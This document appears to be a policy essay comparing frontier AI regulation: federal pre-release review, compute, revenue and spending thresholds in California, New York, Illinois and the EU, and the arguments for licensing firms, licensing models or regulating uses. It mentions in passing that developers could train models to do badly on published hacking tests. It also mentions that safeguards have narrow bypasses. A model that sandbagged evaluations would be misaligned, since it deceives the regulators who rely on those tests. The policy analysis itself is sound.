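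Several dangers fall outside the programme. The order's threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not meet it. According to Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, the vetting would focus on American developers' top-tier products and exempt lower-cost ones. The framework also cannot reach foreign developers who do not volunteer. If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7 could give people the same help that led the government to restrict Fable.

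The order also does little about internal deployment. A developer can ask for a designation while it is still building a model, but the access period depends on a planned release, and nothing stops staff from using the model in the meantime. The June export order did apply inside the company, but only to foreign employees. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that risks can also come from several agents sharing tools and data, which a cyber test of one model would not capture. She would extend review to whoever assembles and runs such a system.

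### Problems caused by unpublished criteria

De Mooy objects mainly to the procedure. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She would also let a developer release its model once the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. The FDA's 30-day rule for starting drug trials works similarly.

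Reviews of individual models need not have these faults. Drug and reactor regulators judge products under published rules, and applicants know what evidence to bring. A secret system for rating AI companies would leave developers just as unable to predict or challenge a decision. Anthropic complained that applying the government's apparent standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry, since every model's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. A published threshold for how serious a bypass must be before the government intervenes would have answered much of that complaint. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would consider how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easily people could find and use it.

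Testing models does involve some secrecy, however. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Rules about a company's security or record keeping carry less of this risk. As a compromise, De Mooy proposes classifying the tests but publishing the conditions that trigger them, as export rules for encryption have long done by stating the key length. That would let a developer know before training whether to expect a review. This would be harder if the condition were a measured ability, because the developer may not know what a model can do until after training.

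The settlement with Anthropic also covered more than the two models. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside government testers, report serious bypasses quickly and provide computing power for joint research. A senior official had blamed the company's conduct for the order, and these promises also concern its conduct. Most of them would remain useful after newer models replaced Fable 5.

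## Coverage rules based on compute, spending and revenue

Outsiders cannot tell which models the federal review programme covers, because the government sets the threshold with a classified test. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union publish their thresholds, which all start with the computing power used to train a model. The three states also apply a revenue test to the developer. Developers have some room to decide what to count towards these figures.

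### Counting training compute

Engineers can estimate training compute from the model or from the chips. To start from the model, they count operations per token (a word or part of a word). The model performs about two operations per weight when it reads a token in training, and the training algorithm needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. This gives a rule of thumb:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

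*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Training a model with one trillion weights on that much text would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count in this calculation.

Engineers can estimate compute from the chips used by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. A developer running 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of top speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

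The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute from either the model's architecture or chip usage. Developers do the calculation themselves, but a cloud company that rents out the chips could check an estimate based on chip usage. Bommasani and colleagues count this outside check among the strengths of compute thresholds, along with the fact that developers can estimate compute before training begins.

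### What belongs in the total

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies later. New York and Illinois use almost the same words. For the trillion-weight model at 9 × 10^25, coverage could depend on the items that remain in dispute.

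In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour what worked. If the developer spent another 2 × 10^25 operations on this, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be a "frontier model" in all three states. Much of that computing goes into producing the attempts, and a developer might argue that only adjusting the weights is training. This argument looks weak because the statutes count computing for reinforcement learning without separating its parts. The EU Act refers more vaguely to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Caputo doubted in early 2025 that this phrase covered the new reasoning models unless regulators stretched its meaning, but the Commission has since treated later training as part of the same model.

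*Synthetic data* is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Writing each token takes about two operations per weight, so a trillion-weight model would use 2 × 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens. The state definitions do not mention this compute, and a developer could plausibly leave it out. The Commission usually requires developers to count it if the data is private. Counting it could raise the trained model's total from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, for example.

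Distillation leaves a larger gap, because a distilled model's compute total does not normally include the compute used to train the model it was distilled from. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that clause and adopted California's language.

None of the three state laws mentions failed runs. On a plain reading, a run whose weights the developer threw away does not count, because no existing model was built from it. A run that crashed and resumed from a saved copy does count, since the earlier work is still in the weights. The hard case is a developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations on a disappointing model, learns from its mistakes, and uses another 6 × 10^25 on a better one. Leaving out the first run is sensible if the law is meant to estimate what the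 second model can do, but less so if it is meant to identify companies with the means to build dangerous models.

Learning after deployment would be even harder to handle. A model that kept updating its weights in use could cross the threshold months after its release, with no clear date for the crossing. The state laws count modifications that "the developer applies", which might not include what a copy learns from a customer's work. This matters little while most models have fixed weights.

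The compute a model uses to answer questions does not count, although GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much it can matter.

The definitions also exclude many companies that work with large models. Under California's and New York's laws, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model using little compute apparently does not qualify. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models do not qualify either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So a firm that built a much better scaffold for hacking around another developer's model would have no duties under these laws.

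### How each trigger can fail

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to reach it in February 2025, according to Maldonado. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* states that only a handful of models exceed it today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a rule meant for the most advanced models will cover many ordinary ones. More efficient training will also let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also miss more dangerous ones.

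The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* attributes this weakness to the use of compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute also becomes a worse measure once companies have a reason to keep it low. Toner and Fist compare the problem to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which leads some customers to split large payments into smaller ones. The state laws block the simplest AI version of this, in which a developer stops just short of 10^26 operations, releases the model and then resumes training, but they do not block the use of distillation to stay below the threshold.

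The 2023 order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The state laws have no equivalent. They cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised biology model falls outside them however much compute its training used.

As computing gets cheaper, spending thresholds tend to cover less, while compute thresholds tend to cover more. If the price of computing had halved, a model at SB 1047's $100 million cost floor, or at the similar floor in New York's law before the 2026 amendments, would have needed twice as many operations to stay covered. SB 1047 used average market prices, so a company with its own cheap chips could not have avoided coverage by showing that it spent less.

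A trigger based on a company's whole research budget, such as the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would count spending on failed runs and synthetic data without any special accounting. But whether a company met it would depend on which projects it classed as AI research, and on whether it moved some of them to a partner.

Revenue is easier to check, since companies already report it for tax and to investors. The three states put a frontier developer in their stricter tier, as a "large frontier developer", if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the tier by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that passed $500 million in early 2027 would not enter the stricter tier until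 2028. The test also misses laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against basing coverage on general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and because huge firms that are only experimenting with AI would be covered. The state laws avoid the second problem by also setting a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so a bank with high revenue but no frontier model has no duties under them.

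A capability trigger tracks danger most closely, but a developer can apply it only after training, so it cannot impose duties that should start earlier. It also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is breaking the rule or is not covered by it.

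Coverage depends partly on whether a rule compares models with a fixed benchmark or with the current frontier. An early version of SB 1047 would also have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because that level was fixed, ordinary models would eventually have passed it. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones at the time. This keeps the group small, but an older model could drop out of it while remaining just as dangerous.

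Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that need a closer look. The EU's rule is similar. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can challenge this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as test results, training data size and number of users.

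The EU can also update its figure more easily, since the Commission can amend it without a new act of Parliament. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

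### The four laws compared

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois details below come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

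| Law | Trigger | Object of the duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | A general-purpose model with capabilities matching the most advanced; presumed above 10^25 operations | Each model: testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model's sale, or its withdrawal |
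| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations; stricter tier above $500 million in revenue | The firm's safety framework and internal use (stricter tier); a report on each new model; serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, stricter tier only |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but incidents within 72 hours; large firms also file a disclosure statement every two years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, stricter tier only |
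| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York, with a yearly statement and a yearly outside audit of large firms | Same as New York |

The EU also places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk, who must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

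Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access to a model. The Commission can therefore act against a single model or penalise the whole company.

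The American penalties are much smaller. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million is 0.01 per cent of that revenue, though a state could seek penalties for several violations at once. The stricter tier's main duty is to publish and follow a safety framework describing how the company tests for catastrophic risks and responds to them. Because the company writes the framework itself, it can write a vague one that is easy to follow. Illinois's audit should make breaches easier to find, because the auditor will examine the company's internal controls and see unredacted documents.

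New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day. None of the three state laws lets officials keep a model off the market for safety reasons.

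The state laws cover internal deployment through duties on the developer. They require a public report on a model only when the developer offers it to outsiders. But a large developer's framework must cover risks from its own use of its models, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. This duty applies whether or not a model is released, so it suits models used only internally better than a review at launch would.

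Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill with similar rules, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft keeps the figure of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that, unlike the state laws, the draft also sets a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, and that it allows penalties of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override the three state laws.

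In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

### Three invented companies

The differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose that three unrelated companies offer their models in the EU and all three states in 2028:

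- Alder is a large laboratory with $10 billion in revenue and three models above 10^26 operations.
- Birch is a start-up with $40 million in revenue and one model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which its investors paid for.
- Cedar is a retailer with $50 billion in revenue. It has trained 20 separate general-purpose models with 8 × 10^24 operations each.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
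| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties for all three models; fine up to $300 million | Systemic-risk duties; fine up to €15 million | Lighter duties for all 20 models; fine up to $1.5 billion |
| California SB 53 | Full duties; up to $1 million per violation | Basic report on the model, and incident reports; no fine | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Full duties and a disclosure statement; up to $3 million for later violations | Same as California | No duties |
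| Illinois SB 315 | Full duties, a disclosure statement and a yearly audit; up to $3 million for later violations | Same as California | No duties |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Covered | Exempt if its revenue is below the draft's floor | Not covered |

Every rule covers Alder, so the choice of trigger hardly matters for a company that is both rich and at the frontier.

Cedar has used 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total, more than the American threshold, but the laws do not add its models' compute together. That is reasonable if the models are as modest as their compute suggests. If Cedar distilled one of its models from Alder's best model and nearly matched it, the Commission could designate Cedar's model as a systemic risk, but the state laws would still not apply. A trigger based on research spending would cover Cedar if its AI budget were large enough, even if none of its models was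 dangerous.

Birch is the most worrying case, because its model may be as dangerous as any of Alder's. All three states require it to publish a report on the model, but the report need only cover matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Birch does not have to disclose any risk assessment or explain how it protects its weights. It would have to report a theft of the weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft led to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. Birch would face no civil penalties under the three laws for ignoring these duties, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

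The EU treats Birch much more strictly. Birch must secure its model and assess the model's risks, as Alder must, and the maximum fine is more than a third of Birch's annual revenue. That could discourage a start-up from offering its model in Europe.

The states could narrow this gap by requiring every developer above 10^26 operations to protect its weights and report thefts, with fines in proportion to revenue. Small companies would still avoid most of the paperwork if the framework and audit requirements applied only to large firms. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that problem to a future law.

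## The argument for regulating developers, and the replies

California, New York and Illinois start from a model's training compute and then look at the developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start from the developer. They set out four main claims in their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute:

- safety often depends on a developer's systems and processes, and not on a model alone;
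- some dangers involve no model at all;
- firms change more slowly than models;
- regular reports from a firm would spare the law from having to define a "new model".

Some of these claims support firm-wide duties much better than they support a trigger based on the firm.

Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined the White House science office before the Carnegie paper came out. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) announced that he would join OpenAI that July to head a new team on frontier AI policy. The Carnegie paper predates that job by a year, but Ball has an interest in the outcome in his later arguments.

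### The billion-dollar trigger

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending must go toward advanced models, trained on large and varied data, that aim to match or surpass typical human thinking across many subjects, so a bank's fraud detector would not count. Because planned spending counts, the law would cover a fast-growing laboratory in the year it began to spend heavily, whereas the states' revenue test would take effect a year late.

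Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration. Legislators could pick another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what a covered firm would have to do. At a minimum, the law might require it to disclose how it trains, tests and internally deploys its models. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside audits before especially risky decisions. They say they may disagree with each other about these details. They would keep a smaller role for rules on models and uses.

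They want a high threshold so that start-ups avoid the paperwork and a regulator with few experts can concentrate on a handful of companies. But some dangerous companies would escape regulation. Suppose Birch, the invented start-up with one very large model, spent $300 million on computing for that model and $500 million on staff, data and failed experiments. Its $800 million total would leave it outside the law, even though its model used three times the training compute in the state thresholds.

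### Safety in systems and processes

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". They imagine a developer with two models, a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is very alarming alone, but the developer could create a serious danger by letting them work together. A company might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with too little compute to meet a regulatory threshold. Or it might use a model with hidden faults to train later models or watch for intruders, so that one failure could spread through everything the company builds.

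Products from 2026 give this claim some support. GPT-6 Astra did far better on one test with different software around it, and Anthropic sold one set of weights as both Fable and Mythos.

But weights still matter a great deal. Better software explained only part of Astra's lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief who copies a model gets its abilities without the company's monitoring or filters. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some of the more extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model", according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Good processes can keep dangerous weights inside a company but cannot make them harmless once they get out.

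The system around a model may also belong to someone other than the model's developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies, or firms working for them, to control the most widely used systems for the foreseeable future. But outsiders already build powerful scaffolds for models they did not train, as the makers of the Strands Agents software kit did for Claude Opus 5. When an outside company assembles the system, the argument supports regulating that company.

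A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports a similar position for a different reason. It objects to certifying AI systems before release because nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, much as society supervises drivers and doctors. This is a good argument against relying on a single approval, but a law could also require continuing tests of each model, as the EU's does. The argument therefore gives officials a reason to examine more than the model and to keep doing so after release, but not a reason to skip testing the model.

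### Dangers that involve no model

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about a developer's own models would not address some failures within the company. The company might fail to protect a valuable training method, allowing a hostile government to steal it and build a powerful model of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems the developer relies on for safety. Executives might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such failures.

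The claim is correct, but it concerns what the duty covers, not what triggers it. SB 1047 had a model-based trigger and still imposed duties on the company's security and senior staff. A law could extend the same duties to training methods and staff vetting without a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a hybrid of this kind would bring many of the benefits they want.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it is not obvious how, or even whether, firm-wide rules should regulate internal governance and the handling of secrets. A law that described which algorithms were dangerous might reveal something useful to a foreign rival. Inspectors who learned a company's secrets would also become targets for spies. A regulator could reduce that risk by checking who has access to a training method without taking a copy of it.

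### Stable firms and changing models

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the few firms at the frontier to change far more slowly than their models. Four companies alone release about 50 models a year. Most legislators are generalists, who can follow changes in a short list of companies more easily than changes in training methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that developers were already adjusting their models' weights almost weekly, and that continual learning could make the idea of a single fixed model even less useful.

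A trigger based on the firm also avoids a problem with automated research. A developer could use a model above the compute threshold to discover a more efficient design, then build a stronger model that falls below the threshold. A compute rule would have to specify whether the new model is covered because its predecessor was, while a spending rule would still cover the company.

But the list of important firms can change quickly. DeepSeek became a serious competitor without being one of the industry's largest firms. Silicon Valley Bank grew faster than its supervisors could adjust. A company can also keep its name while replacing its managers and internal rules, which is why the FDA planned to consider new appraisals of software makers after mergers and reorganisations.

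Falling costs create a larger problem. Ball estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If development costs fell that fast, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A fixed spending threshold would still identify the companies at the frontier, but many firms below the threshold would gain capabilities that had once worried the regulator. Spending would therefore be a poor guide to who could do serious harm. This does not defeat Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, because they mainly want to cover new dangers at the frontier.

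### Periodic reports

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a covered developer might report at fixed intervals on its tests and precautions, and on whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update, a new system or a new kind of training. Officials would not have to decide which versions count as the same model, a problem that complicates the European Commission's guidelines.

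The reporting intervals would have to be short, because the typical top model stays in the lead for only about seven weeks. Even a quarterly report could arrive after a new model had lost its lead. Regulators would therefore rely mainly on the duty to disclose major decisions as they happen.

That duty depends on the company's judgement about what counts as a large gain or risk. Southern California Edison made a comparable judgement when it wrongly decided that its new steam generators at San Onofre did not need approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply, persuasively, that capabilities and risks are difficult to measure under any law. Officials and companies would do better to argue about whether an update makes a model more dangerous than about whether the result counts as a new model.

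Companies may also avoid looking for bad news. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to triggers based on dangerous capabilities because a developer could escape the law by not testing for them. Their reporting duty has a milder version of this weakness, since a company that tests little has little to disclose. But the law would cover the company whatever it found, and its description of its tests would show officials how little it had done. The fourth claim still holds as advice on drafting a disclosure rule, but disclosure alone would not give officials the power to stop a release.

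### Evasion through corporate structure

A company could try to avoid a $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries that each spend $400 million. American law already has tools for this:

- courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible when they abuse a company's separate legal status;
- bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of closely connected companies;
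- labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer;
- banking law looks at who controls a company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these tools would work especially well for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a sham division would be obvious.

They are probably right about subsidiaries, but real partnerships are harder to regulate. An independent data company could pay to produce the synthetic data on which a developer trains its model, or a cloud company could fund research in return for a share of the revenue. Both are genuine arrangements, but each could keep the developer's own spending below the threshold. A statute would need to specify whose spending counts toward the threshold when several independent companies contribute to one project.

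Companies also have some freedom to decide what they call research, but those that claim tax relief for it have a reason to report a large figure to the tax authority. A developer that reported $1.4 billion there and $900 million to the AI regulator would have to explain the difference. The comparison would be imperfect because tax rules also cover other kinds of research, but it would give officials a place to start.

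### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to companies far behind the frontier. They reply that governments would still need to oversee the leading developers, where new risks tend to appear first, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They worry that strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might threaten personal liberty and fail without international cooperation. They have more faith in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

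How soon this becomes urgent depends on how far behind the other developers are. Epoch AI estimates that the recent lag has averaged four months for the best open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* judges that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, already matches the best of the previous generation of American models. The article expects Chinese companies to take longer to catch up with Anthropic's Mythos, because they have fewer chips and American developers are making distillation harder.

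A four-month lag leaves a slow regulator little time. Suppose that an American company releases a model with a dangerous new ability on 1 January. On average, an open-weight model of similar general ability would appear around the start of May. If the regulator first learned of the danger from a report at the end of March, it would have about a month to warn hospitals or help companies fix their software. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reports could give earlier notice, because they would cover models still in training. The four-month figure is an average for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly.

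Open-weight models might also affect which firms stay above a spending trigger. Ball thinks free models will drain investment from the frontier. If Ball is right, the trigger could gradually lose some of the firms it was meant to cover. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes Ball's view, arguing that free models pose little threat while customers are willing to pay for the best abilities.

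A government can put some pressure on foreign developers through their customers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to confidentially disclose to the government each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Businesses would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so foreign developers would need to register to sell to them. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials could also suspend its registration to stop businesses from using it.

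This would work reasonably well for banks and software companies, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading published weights. Approving individual models would not stop that either, so foreign open-weight models are not a strong reason to prefer model-based to firm-based regulation. A stronger reason is that a compute or capability test can cover a small domestic developer like Birch, which a high spending threshold would miss.

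### Stopping a particular model

A law that only supervises firms could leave officials unable to act against one dangerous model. Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, complains that California and New York require disclosure without letting regulators pause a model or demand improvements. Ball and Ramakrishnan's lightest option would not give regulators these powers either. But a law could use their trigger, which covers firms by their spending, and still let the regulator order a firm to repair or withdraw a model. They take no position on whether it should.

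Without the power to act against a single model, officials would have to rely on penalties against the whole company, such as the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets. A regulator worried about one AI model might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty on uncertain evidence. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to take even much smaller steps.

Open weights make the gap more serious because the company cannot take them back, even if ordered to. A prior check on the particular model is therefore hardest to replace when the weights will be published. Ball wrote in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change. He saw deciding that question as one job of a frontier governance system.

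### The case for licensing models

Twenty-four researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early case for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper identifies three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during training or after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent customers from misusing a model. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them publicly. Rules for hospitals or power companies would not reach criminals who could use a leaked model.

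Anderljung and colleagues' most demanding proposal was a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. For the second licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a training run. They compared this with the American programme that requires laboratories to register before handling the most dangerous pathogens. They added in a footnote that governments could license either the activity or the entity. So even this early case for licensing models included a good deal of firm-based regulation.

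They considered licensing excessive for the models of 2023, and warned that rushing it could burden safety research and lock in immature standards. They said governments first needed better tests and more expert staff. The danger now looks greater, since OpenAI rates two of its latest models at its own Critical level for cybersecurity. But American officials have not published the standards for their 2026 review programme. Ball complained in a June 2026 post for the Foundation for American Innovation that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to gain approval.

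Several of the 24 have since favoured other tools, though none of this work amounts to a collective change of mind:

- Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an article also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, call for strong oversight, transparent reporting and effective risk management.
- Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend broad safety principles at first, with regulators closely watching how developers apply them, and more specific rules later.
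- Hadfield's register would require disclosure without setting a safety standard, though suspension would still let officials act against a single model.
- Brundage, in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, finds much to like in Ball's plan for private oversight. Developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify them, and would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse in return.

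Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to licensing within days of the 2023 paper. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so a regulator that insisted on safety would let the public use only restricted services such as ChatGPT, while a few companies, and anyone who stole from them, kept the full models. New competitors would need permission to match the leaders, who would have a strong incentive to influence the licensing board.

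Regulating only developers that spend above a threshold would partly answer this objection, because a small company could catch up without asking permission. Howard's worry about the power of insiders is also a reason to oversee how companies use their most capable models internally, which a licence for public release would not cover. His own proposal, to regulate applications, would reach insiders only if the law counted a developer's private use as an application.

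In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball objects on commercial grounds that each week of delay for review shortens the few months in which a new model earns most of its money, before competitors catch up. He also argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. These objections are stronger against long or unpredictable reviews than against a short one with published rules.

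Some recent supporters of model rules see them as an addition to other regulation. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the United Kingdom to require testing before deployment while its existing regulators continue to supervise AI in their own fields. He notes that most frontier companies have already voluntarily agreed with the government on principles that could largely meet this need.

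### The case for regulating uses

The venture capital firm a16z compares AI to a hammer, noting that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not create a special system to control how hammers are made. It argues that rules on model development would burden start-ups without making criminals any more liable for fraud. The firm invests in such start-ups, so it has an interest in this conclusion. An essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum takes the same side in its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

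Howard would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to undergo safety checks and audits before making the riskiest connections. He would also protect the points where harm could occur, such as equipment that prints DNA. Anderljung and colleagues also support screening DNA orders, so this measure does not depend on how the debate about regulating models is settled.

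Rules on use work well when the harm comes from how an identifiable organisation applies a system. A bank's lending decisions, for example, depend on its data, staff and appeals process as well as its software. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should consider the whole chain of risk around a use, not just the AI system. An examiner overseeing a frontier developer would know little about most of that chain.

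The approach is much weaker against the dangers that concern frontier regulators most. Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But a thief can steal the weights before release, and the developer's own staff may be the first users. The hammer comparison also has limits, because governments control some dangerous materials before anyone misuses them, including the pathogens in the American registration programme. The threat of punishment afterwards may not deter a terrorist or a hostile state.

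Legislators would also have to foresee which uses matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is nearly impossible for general-purpose systems, and they fear that broad rules would slow adoption. Drawing on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they argue that new technologies spread best when many people experiment with them, and that requiring paperwork for each use moves the decision up to senior managers. This is a fair criticism of the broad Texas bill, but it applies less well to narrow rules, such as requiring a safety audit before a company connects AI to a power grid.

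Ball objects to model regulators on political grounds, and his objection bears on all three approaches. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional written during the debate over SB 1047, he imagines an agency set up to prevent AI catastrophes that then has little to do. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and teachers' unions press politicians to respond. Because the agency already regulates the models those parents use, it invokes its vague safety standard to demand company records and gradually comes to regulate how AI is used. One reader replied that without any agency, politicians would react to a scandal by passing something broader and worse.

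The same pressure would affect a regulator of firms, perhaps more strongly, because it could ask about almost anything a company does. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) criticizes Ball on related grounds, warning that when people treat AI as one thing instead of several layers, any risk can seem to justify sweeping oversight. Legislators could limit this by listing the harms a regulator may act on, as SB 1047 did with mass casualties and very costly cyberattacks. The regulator would still have access to much of the company's work, but it would have to connect each demand to one of those harms.

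## Placing examiners inside AI developers

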